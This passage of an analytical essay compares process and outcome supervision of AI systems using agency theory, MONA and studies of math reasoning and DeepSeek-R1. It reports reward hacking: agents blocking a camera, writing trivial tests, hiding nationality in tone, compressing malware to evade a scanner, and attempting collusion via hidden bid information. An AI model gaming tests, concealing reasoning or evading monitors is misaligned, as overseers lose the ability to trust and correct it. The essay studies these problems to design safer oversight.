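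The most demanding premise is that people or AI systems can break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. People can then demonstrate each short task or give feedback on it. For a literature review, the steps might be to clarify the question, search for papers, discard the weak studies and summarize the rest. Breaking a task down this way is possible where task programmability is high, but in Ouchi's research laboratory nobody knows the right steps in advance.

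If all this holds, nobody has to optimize the system for a measure of its final results, so there is no such measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this safety by construction. They add that supervising process would help AI systems with tasks whose results take decades to appear, such as forecasting the long-term effects of a policy. Systems trained on results improve fastest where feedback is quick, for example at keeping people watching videos.

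An overseer's judgment of a step is itself a measure, so an agent may still be able to game it. The loan experiment does not settle whether agents would do so, because it combined a check on conduct with a reward for the final decision. A fairer test would remove the influence of later results on earlier steps.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), does this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors an action according to

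reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

With MONA, training favors an action according to

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The training is "myopic" because it ignores what happens after the step, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead. The model can still learn to follow long plans, but only if their steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

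Suppose the model in the programming experiment writes code that passes 70% of the tests when they are thorough and 100% when they are trivial. Correct tests of either kind earn a reward of 0.1, because the researchers gave test writing a tenth of the weight of the code. Ordinary training gives thorough tests a total reward of 0.8 and trivial tests 1.1, so it favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the step of writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so training doesn't favor trivial ones.

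Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this point. MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, but not its incentive to influence the approval.

In both language experiments, MONA and ordinary training used the same scores and differed only in how far the scores carried back to earlier steps. MONA models earned lower training scores on the programming problems but did better on the separate tests. On the sorting problem, the MONA model simply sorted the list. In the loan experiment, the MONA models scored about 0.4, the most they could earn without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality barely affected their scores.

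The third environment was a simulated grid, usually four squares by four, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects a box falling in, and the designers wanted the agent to push in only one. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one. MONA also corrected an agent that the researchers had started with the cheating strategy.

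The grid experiments varied the overseer's foresight and the number of later steps that training took into account. An agent that looked further ahead tended to perform better but was more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range in which it did well without cheating. The overseer's approval was calculated from the ideal strategy with random errors added, which is far more reliable than a person's judgment of an unfamiliar task.

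Ordinary training does not always discover a hack. In another environment, left out of their main results, Farquhar and colleagues had two AI agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in their bids, but never settled on one, so the researchers couldn't test whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

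MONA's drawbacks are harder to measure than its benefits. It will almost always earn a lower training score than ordinary reinforcement learning, but in these experiments much of the score it gave up would have come from cheating or from using nationality. None of the environments included a good strategy that the overseer couldn't recognize. The researchers accept that MONA would probably miss such strategies. Their example is Move 37, which the AlphaGo program played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

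### Gaming the approval itself

MONA is designed to stop hacks that need at least two steps. In the programming experiment, a model can still cheat in the second step alone by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think single-step hacks are often easier to detect if the developer keeps each step small enough to judge accurately. They also suggest letting the model explain its action before the overseer approves it, but warn that this can make single-step hacks more likely.

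The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises the same problem in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023). He discusses Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, rather than Stuhlmüller and Byun's, and says people now also call it MONA. Byrnes at first regarded the word "process" as close to a shell game, because each step an overseer sees is the result of thinking the overseer may not see. He expects this kind of training to produce proposals that look better than they are. Their explanations could gradually become manipulative, or false where the auditors can't check them. But he agrees with Karnofsky that misleading an auditor about a single step is much less dangerous than a hidden plan to escape human control.

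An AI agent can also learn to look diligent. Suppose an overseer counts every check as 1 and rewards it, though a real check is worth 1 and a check done for show is worth nothing. With the same costs as in the software example, the best reward strength is 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25. This is half of what the principal could get by specifying conduct perfectly, but four times the 0.0625 available from rewarding passed tests. At full strength, rewarding checks gives a surplus of zero, compared with −0.5 for rewarding passed tests. Measures of conduct can therefore be better even when agents game them, as long as the gaming only wastes effort. This advantage disappears if an overseer approves a dangerous step because the agent surrounded it with impressive checks.

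### When approval follows results

An overseer can bring back the incentives of an outcome-based contract by basing approval on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment. They gave the summary to a separate copy of the model that they were not training, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the decision's score as the approval, instead of having another model judge the summary. The model in training soon learned again to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because a tone that influenced the other copy earned more approval.

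This also limits a remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests, which is to give the measurable and unmeasurable parts of a job to different agents. Here a different agent made the final decision, but the first agent's reward still depended on it.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
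|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI agent continues | Excludes steps whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high score that comes from a hack |
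| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the score | The AI agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the AI agent finish the task in a simulation | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Has the AI agent finish the task in reality | Is the same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the second method will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments.

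The list is not evidence against rehearsing a step before allowing an agent to take it for real. A shop that has an AI agent practice moving its customer records on a spare copy uses the result to decide whether to give permission. But if a developer used the results of many such rehearsals as training rewards, the model could learn to do whatever made a rehearsal look successful.

### Would such a system be good enough to use?

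Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version solves a narrow problem by stopping training from accidentally reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power that help with the task. His stronger objection is that the "alignment tax", the capability that developers give up for safety, would be very high and perhaps make powerful systems useless.

An overseer who judges single steps lacks the context of the whole project. Suppose an AI agent designing an airplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature it uses to temper steel. An auditor would have to know a great deal about the design to tell whether this was a good idea. The auditor must also pick out the one proposal that would advance the project from many that look similar, because the agent's training gives the agent no stake in the project's success. Byrnes thinks that a good enough audit could come close to redoing the project.

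Rewarding an AI agent for learning is also difficult. An agent might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is unsure, so training would reward purchases that look informative to the auditor, even if the agent already knows the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues partly answer these objections. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one. Since approval happens during training, it can be slow and expensive, and a developer could even commission a research project to judge one step. A developer can also use longer steps, which require less context from the overseer but leave more room for hacking within each step. But their language experiments had only two steps, so they provide almost no evidence about long projects, where Byrnes expects the drawbacks to be greatest.

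Byrnes assumes that the most advanced future systems will learn by a particular kind of reinforcement learning, and he says his argument may not apply to systems built on language models. He also thinks the cost may be zero or even negative for today's systems.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge the competitive pressure on developers, who can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure. They say this approach has repeatedly won in computer vision and language processing. They hope that if early advanced systems cause trouble, developers will switch to supervising process for the most important uses, provided that someone has already worked out how to do it.

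### Keeping monitoring separate from reward

A developer can also observe conduct without rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI agent, trained to make money through a computer, that discovers it can send people malicious software and demand a ransom. A simple scanner on outgoing messages would probably catch this. But if the developer used the scanner's alarms as penalties in ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. The behavior would then be harder to detect, and the agent would still have the same reason to do it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

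Researchers have found that rewarding a model for good-looking reasoning can also make its written reasoning less truthful, because the model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it. The loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the penalty may have had little to do with the concealment.

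This qualifies Holmstrom's finding that a contract should include any signal that carries extra information about the agent's action. In the earlier programming example, a test log appeared in 95% of careful runs and 10% of careless ones, so a bonus for the log looked like a cheap incentive. But once the log earns a bonus, a careless agent has a reason to run a few token tests. If 90% of careless runs then produced a log, a log would be only about 1.06 times as likely after careful work as after careless work, and the overseer would lose a good source of evidence.

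OpenAI says it keeps models' written reasoning away from the automated graders that score them in training. In agency theory's terms, the developer monitors behavior and rewards outcomes. This keeps the reasoning more useful as evidence, but the model still has an incentive to game the measure of results, so the developer has to rely on noticing when it does.

A developer who finds a hack in a model's reasoning can fix the faulty test that made it possible, which keeps the reasoning out of the reward. If the developer instead discards models whose reasoning mentions hacks and continues training the others, this can undermine the separation between reasoning and reward, because the remaining models may include some that hack without mentioning it.

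## Rewarding steps or rewarding results when training a model

A developer's choice between process supervision and outcome supervision depends on the risk of gaming, how much a model can learn from each attempt, and how much the scoring costs.

### Which step deserved the score?

Suppose an AI agent takes 20 steps to finish a task. Each step has a 95% chance of going right, independently of the others, and the run succeeds only if all 20 do, which happens about 36% of the time. If the developer scores only the result, a failure raises the chance that any particular step was faulty from 5% to just 7.8%, so the developer learns very little about where the mistake was. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is known as the credit assignment problem.

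Training gets around this problem by repetition. Suppose the agent sometimes uses a method at step 8 that works 95% of the time and sometimes one that works 85% of the time. The better method raises the whole run's chance of success from 32.1% to 35.8%. The table shows how many runs with each method it takes before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance variation.

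| What the developer scores | Success rate, better method | Success rate, worse method | Runs needed with each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the run | 35.8% | 32.1% | About 1,260 |
| Step 8, without errors | 95% | 85% | 70 |
| Step 8, with one score in ten wrong at random | 86% | 78% | About 180 |
| Step 8, by a scorer who rejects a fifth of sound uses of the better method | 76% | 85% | About 150, but the worse method looks better |

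Random errors in the step scores slow learning, but learning from steps is still much faster than learning from results. Consistent errors are worse, because extra runs only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

Scoring steps takes fewer runs than scoring results, but it may not take fewer judgments. A developer who doesn't know that step 8 is the problem has to score all 20 steps in 140 runs, which takes 2,800 judgments. Scoring results takes about 2,500. If people do the judging, the two methods take similar amounts of labor. If a program can check the results, scoring them takes almost no labor.

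### Noise without a risk premium

In the linear contract model, the cost of having the agent bear risk rises in proportion to the variance of the result. The number of training runs needed to tell two methods apart also rises in proportion to the variance, but the developer's expense is computing rather than wages. The developer can also average out luck by repeating the task, which an employer can rarely do with one employee.

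Credit assignment hardly comes up in the contract model because the agent does it. A salesperson on commission usually has some idea which calls led to a sale, and can act on that even if the employer never finds out which ones they were. In basic outcome supervision, the training algorithm gives every step in a run the same credit, including steps that contributed nothing, and relies on many runs to distinguish the steps that help from those that don't.

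### Right answers and right reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and started every version from the same language model.

For outcome supervision, the model attempted the training problems many times, and the researchers trained it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. Outcome supervision needs a label of one to four tokens per question, while process supervision needs hundreds of tokens.

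Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers picked one solution per problem, using either the most common answer or a reward model, which is a model trained to score solutions. One reward model learned from whether final answers were right, and another learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

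The researchers measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer. They also measured what they call trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step.

| How the model learned | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
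| From written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of supervision produced similar answers but different reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model has to work out how many he uses in two days. A model trained on right answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12. The faulty step doesn't matter to someone who only needs the number, but it would confuse a student.

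The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per version, and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. Scoring steps is therefore unreliable even for grade-school arithmetic, and the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to be meaningful.

The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%), which makes the two methods harder to separate. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this kind of model to reward a language model that had never trained on written solutions, the language model's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where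 a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other work, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell when to trust an answer. Uesato and colleagues let the models skip the 30% of problems where the reward model's score was lowest. This cut the rate of wrong answers about fivefold among versions trained on written solutions, in one case from 14.1% to 2.7%, but only threefold for the version trained on right answers. The kind of supervision made no noticeable difference on unfamiliar pre-algebra problems, where every version got more than 60% wrong.

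Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process supervision suits most others. Their example of the first kind is computer chip layout, where a program can measure area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge.

### Step labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of much harder problems, and found a clear advantage for process supervision. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains the design. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a verifier, also called a reward model, estimated which were correct. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learned to predict whether the final answer was right. Under process supervision, people judged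 each step and the verifier learned to predict their judgments.

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues. They found that carefully choosing which solutions to label made the labels more useful. Their process-supervised system solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. If that is a relative gain, outcome supervision would have solved about 72%.

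The two studies do not contradict each other much, since the later one used harder problems and far more labels. Its step labels trained a verifier that picked among finished solutions, so the experiment didn't show what happens when a model is rewarded for each step it writes.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed that process supervision also has the benefit of directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. This is an advantage for a tutor but a weaker benefit for safety, because the reasoning people endorse may not be the reasoning that led to the answer.

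### Why results can be enough in theory

Neither experiment could show whether results are inherently harder to learn from than steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that results are no harder to learn from, up to polynomial factors in the length of the run.

Jia and colleagues model a run as *H* steps, each with a true reward. Process data include the reward for every step, while outcome data include only the total. To learn from outcome data, they search a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They use this function to fill in the missing step rewards and then apply any learning method designed for process data.

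Errors could cancel out, so that a function overrates the first half of a run, underrates the second half and still matches the total. But if many runs reach the same midpoint by different routes and leave it by different routes, the errors must cancel for every combination of first and second halves to match every total. That is possible only if the error in each half is nearly the same on every route.

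For any policy, meaning any way of choosing actions, the gap between its estimated average reward and its true one is at most about

*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|ℛ|/δ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula leaves out a constant factor. The number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy grows with *H*³, so doubling the length of a run multiplies that number by eight. This growth is steep, but much slower than doubling with every extra step.

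The theorem depends on *C*, which measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some situation and how often that action occurs there in the data. Suppose the data come from an agent that chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the policy being evaluated always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, each required action appears in half the runs, so *C* is 2, but all 20 appear together in only about one run in a million. The theorem shows that covering single actions is enough for outcome supervision, although researchers had assumed that the data needed to cover complete sequences.

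This is less reassuring for language models, because a language model's situation at each step includes all the text so far, so the last situation contains almost the entire run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that *C* then essentially becomes the coverage of complete sequences, which is the million in this example. Process supervision also depends on *C*, so the two methods remain comparable, but both may need an impractical number of runs for the guarantee to hold.

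The theorem also assumes that the recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards. This assumption fails in the face mask problem if the developer cares about the reasoning, because the answer earned full marks despite a wrong step. It fails too if an AI agent edits the tests that score it. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of reporting the same quantity, but a developer often has to choose between measures of different things. They also assume a fixed set of past runs and leave training that generates new runs as it goes to future work.

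### Step scores estimated from results

A developer can score steps without human judges by having the model continue from each step many times and counting how often it succeeds. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd as early uses of this idea.

Jia and colleagues show that the exact form of the score matters. Suppose an agent can begin a task in two ways. The usual way succeeds 70% of the time, whatever the agent does next. The unusual way always succeeds if the agent then takes the right second step, but it currently finds that step only 10% of the time. The agent starts each way half the time, so its average success rate is 40%.

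| First step | Best achievable success rate | Total if each step earns the chance of success after it | Total if each step earns the change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Unusual | 100% | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6 |

Rewarding the change in the chance of success, which researchers call the advantage, favors the better route, while rewarding the chance itself favors the usual, worse route.

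Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the total advantage always leads to the same best policy as maximizing the result. Advantage scores can therefore help with credit assignment, but they keep the incentives of outcome supervision.

### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, almost entirely on results. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran its code against tests. The model earned equally weighted rewards for correct results and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but none for the content of that reasoning. The researchers suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would limit what the model could discover.

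The training algorithm had the model attempt each question 16 times and scored each attempt relative to the other 15. If four attempts were right, each right attempt scored about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 were right or all were wrong, the attempts had no effect on the model. Relative scoring removes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard question, much as a company could adjust its chief executive's bonus for how the rest of the industry performed.

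R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at questions over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Checking every step of those attempts by hand would have taken far more labor than producing Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 labels. The result shows that outcome supervision can be enough, but it is not a controlled comparison with process supervision.

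DeepSeek also said it didn't use learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or results, because models in training tended to exploit them and retraining the reward models took a lot of computing. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek abandoned process reward models, which score individual steps, partly because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

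As a side effect of training on results alone, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a small reward for reasoning in one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

### When no program can check the result

No program can reliably score an essay, so for such tasks DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its DeepSeek-V3 model had compared each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply favor longer ones.

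DeepSeek used these learned rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test graded by an AI model. This is weak evidence of better writing, since DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Better evidence comes from ChatbotArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for style.

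The helpfulness reward depended only on the final answer. A separate safety reward, trained on 106,000 labeled examples, also depended on the written reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning this way may make it less useful to an overseer looking for warning signs.

Guo and colleagues call training on results an open challenge for complex tasks that no reliable reward model can evaluate. For such tasks, they relied on human-prepared examples and added only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

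### Step scores for agents that use tools

Tool-using agents have long runs, which makes credit assignment harder and step scores potentially more valuable. But it is also harder to tell whether a single step was right. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single step is clear-cut in mathematics but not for agents, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Estimating it this way brings back the incentives of outcome supervision. *PRO-Step* notes that most research on process reward models still concerns formal reasoning. It proposes a scorer for models that search for documents. The scorer must judge both whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved text supports it.

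According to *VeriGate* (2026), learned step scorers, also called process reward models, improve credit assignment and learning efficiency, but a model trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a finding by Zheng and colleagues that these scorers also typically fail to generalize to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and that general language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

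*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking steps with ordinary software instead. Each tool declares what kind of input it accepts and what kind of output it returns, and a program confirms that every step complies. This check needs no human labels and uses no learned scorer that the model could fool. However, it misses mistakes that still produce the right kind of output. If an AI agent moving a shop's records copies last year's customer list by mistake, the step passes because the output is still a well-formed list of customers.

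Step scores are most attractive where results arrive slowly. *BioPRM* (2026) applies them to written procedures for biology experiments. Its scorer rates every step, classifies any error by type and separately assesses the whole procedure. Running a procedure in a laboratory takes much longer than checking an arithmetic answer, so a developer would struggle to collect millions of results.

### What training results say about the agency conditions

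In Ouchi's terms, mathematics is work where a principal can judge either behavior or results. DeepSeek chose the cheaper method, as he predicted organizations would. Its choices for other kinds of work also depended on how measurable the results were.

| Kind of work | Check on the result | How DeepSeek trained R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming contests | Cheap, quick and reliable | Large-scale reinforcement learning on results |
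| Software engineering | Possible, but slow | Little reinforcement learning, because each evaluation took too long |
| Writing and open-ended questions | Another model's judgment, which training can exploit | Prepared examples, then a few hundred steps on model-graded rewards |

These are one company's choices, but they fit Uesato and colleagues' rule, and they support proposition 9 more clearly than the studies of sales staff did. Researchers in those studies could only observe which contracts firms used, whereas R1's gains in mathematics and modest gains in software engineering show roughly where rewarding results worked.

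Outcome uncertainty, the condition in proposition 4, mattered much less. A developer can overcome it with more attempts as long as failures are harmless, as they are with practice problems. An AI agent learning to move customer records would need disposable copies to practice on. The shop that later uses the agent moves its real records only once, so it can't average out bad luck over a thousand runs. If the move fails, the overseer can learn almost nothing from the result alone about which of the 20 steps caused the failure.

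## Choosing between step, plan and trajectory approval

Paying an employee for good conduct and approving an AI agent's steps both require someone to judge conduct, but payment comes after the conduct and approval comes before it. An employer who catches a salesperson misleading a customer can withhold that month's bonus, but this doesn't help the misled customer, and it protects later customers only if the salesperson wants the bonus. If a shop refuses to let an AI agent delete its old customer records, it keeps them whatever the agent's goals are.

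A veto works without incentives, but it has drawbacks that a wage doesn't. It stops only errors that the overseer recognizes in advance, and it takes up the overseer's time on every request, including harmless ones. A wage can work with occasional checks because the employee doesn't know when they will come. Standard contract models leave out vetoes, so the closest economic work is on permissions and authority.

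### Permissions set in advance

In Holmstrom's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), the agent knows something the principal doesn't. The principal can't use pay to influence the agent and can only decide which choices the agent may make. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) develops this model.

Suppose an agent decides how much to spend on rented computers for a job. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the agent knows it. The agent likes fast computers, so it prefers to spend $20 more than the right amount.

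| Principal's rule | What the agent spends | Average distance from the right amount |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Always $20 too much | $20 |
| Spend exactly $50 | $50 | $25 |
| Spend up to $80 | $20 too much if the right amount is below $60, otherwise $80 | $16 |

No spending limit does better than $80 here. But if the agent preferred to overspend by $50 or more, the best limit would be $50. The agent would always spend the full $50, so the principal would in effect decide alone. The agent should therefore have less discretion the further its goals are from the principal's. Alonso and Matouschek show that a simple range of permitted choices, such as a spending limit, is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

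The principal also has to stick to the rule, even though an agent that spends $40 has revealed that the right amount is $20. If the principal then cut the budget to $20, the agent would learn to ask for more next time.

An AI agent's permissions work the same way. A shop can let the agent read and copy anything but delete nothing, which protects the old records even if nobody is watching the run. However, a fixed rule can't respond to what happens during the run, so an agent that has copied every record perfectly still can't delete the old ones to finish the job.

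### Formal and real authority

An overseer can also hold a veto without having much influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the boss doesn't find out, they approve what an informed subordinate proposes instead of choosing the project themselves, as long as the two have similar enough interests.

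Suppose an overseer investigates 30% of an AI agent's proposals closely enough to form an independent view, and the agent knows a workable method 90% of the time. The agent's own choice goes ahead in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases, although the overseer approves every one. If the overseer gets busier and investigates only 5%, that share rises to about 86%. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the factors that give subordinates more real authority.

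Leaving subordinates alone may give them more reason to look for good projects, because they don't expect interference. This benefit is probably small with an AI agent, since there is little reason to expect it to try less hard when an overseer might say no.

The model also shows that approving without investigating can be reasonable. If an agent's steps are right 98% of the time, an overseer who knows nothing else about a step will usually do better to approve it, unless an error would do far more harm than a refusal, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that an overseer is careless.

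### Checking only some of the work

An overseer who can't investigate everything has to decide what to check. Townsend (1979) studied this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*.

Suppose a business owes a lender $110, and only the owner knows how much it has earned. The lender can pay for an audit that reveals the earnings exactly. The best arrangement resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender audits only if the owner claims to be unable to pay the $110. An owner who has earned $150 then gains nothing by claiming to have earned only $60, because the audit would expose the lie.

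Auditing at random can be cheaper, as Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*. In the loan example, an owner who earned $150 and reports it honestly keeps $40. An owner who earned $150 but claims $60 keeps $90 if there is no audit, and nothing if there is one and the lender takes all $150. Once the chance of an audit reaches about 56%, the owner no longer gains on average by lying. If the lender could also fine a liar $1,000, a chance of about 5% would be enough.

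Such a fine is impossible when payments can go only from the principal to the agent. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* assumes this for a customer who pays an AI supplier and can buy a second, more accurate check after a cheap first one. Saig and colleagues show that the customer can still make checks very rare by promising larger rewards. For instance, the customer could check every answer at $0.50 each and pay $1 for each good one. Checking one answer in 100 and paying $100 if it is good gives the supplier the same average reward, but cuts the average cost of checking to half a cent per answer.

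The customer could keep improving the contract this way forever, so no contract is best. A supplier that minds risk at all would also dislike contracts that almost always pay nothing. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if either a check can only lower the supplier's pay, as when a closer look at some code uncovers bugs, or the customer can't commit in advance to how often it will check.

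They also computed when a second check is worthwhile, using success rates for six OpenAI models on real software faults. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the customer bought the extra tests under the best contract after both of the first two passed. At higher prices, the customer bought them only after both failed, and at still higher prices bought none.

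In all these models, checks work largely by deterrence, so a rare check can influence work that nobody inspects. But an AI agent has no pay to lose during a job, and an overseer who checks one of its 20 steps at random has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the dangerous one. A shop should therefore choose which steps to check by how much damage each could do. Random checks make more sense when they affect a supplier's pay or, if the developer penalizes violations heavily, a model's training.

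### What each approval level costs the shop

The shop moving its customer records can compare the approval levels by expected cost. The figures in this example are invented.

Each of the 20 steps goes wrong 2% of the time. A wrong deletion costs $10,000 and any other error costs $50, but an error costs nothing if the overseer catches it beforehand. Reviewing a step costs $5 of the overseer's time. The overseer catches 90% of errors if the agent asks for approval only once, but 60% if it asks 20 times. Reviewing the plan costs $10 and halves the error rate. Reviewing the whole run costs $20 and happens too late to prevent the loss of the old records or avoid the $50 cost of another error.

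| What the overseer reviews | Cost of review | Expected loss from a wrong deletion | Expected loss from other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200 | $19 | $219 |
| The whole run | $20 | $200 | $19 | $239 |
| Every step | $100 | $80 | $7.60 | $187.60 |
| The plan | $10 | $100 | $9.50 | $119.50 |
| The deletion step and the whole run | $25 | $20 | $19 | $64 |

A step is worth reviewing if the chance of an error, times the loss it would cause, times the share of errors the overseer catches, exceeds the cost of the review. For the deletion, this product is 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.9 = $180, far more than the $5 cost of a review. For any other step, it is at most $0.90.

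Reviewing the other 19 steps costs $95 in time and makes the overseer less attentive when reviewing the deletion, which adds $60 to the expected loss from a wrong deletion. It prevents only $11.40 of other losses.

Whole-run review prevents none of the losses in the table, so used alone it costs more than no review. It is worthwhile only if undiscovered errors do further damage. The 19 ordinary steps produce an average of 0.38 errors per run, so a review that finds all of them pays for itself if each would otherwise cost at least another $53.

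The ranking changes if every step is reversible. Suppose the shop keeps a backup, so a wrong deletion costs $50 like any other error. Whole-run review then costs $40 in total, compared with $108 for reviewing every step. The backup saves $24 per run even for a shop that already reviews both the deletion and the whole run, because it can stop reviewing the deletion.

Plan review does well in this example because it takes little time and we assume it halves the chance of a wrong deletion. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person approving a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error, meaning a mistake in the details of a command. For example, a plan might correctly say "delete the old database", but the agent might then delete the new one.

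Reviewers can also check both the plan and the deletion. Adding plan review to the last row of the table reduces the total from $64 to $54.50.

### When errors spread

The example assumes that an error costs $50 no matter when the overseer finds it. In many tasks an early error spoils the later steps, so finding it late means redoing more work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how to place checks in such tasks. They first watched eight people use AI agents. The participants commonly checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest.

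Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the user's expected time. Frequent checking requires more confirmations but shortens the search for errors and leaves fewer steps to redo. The model can use a different error rate for each step. Users in the first study were happy with fewer checks when an agent was accurate.

They then tested the model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

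The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so it suits the 19 ordinary steps of the shop's job but not the deletion. It also assumes that the user can recognize errors, but participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

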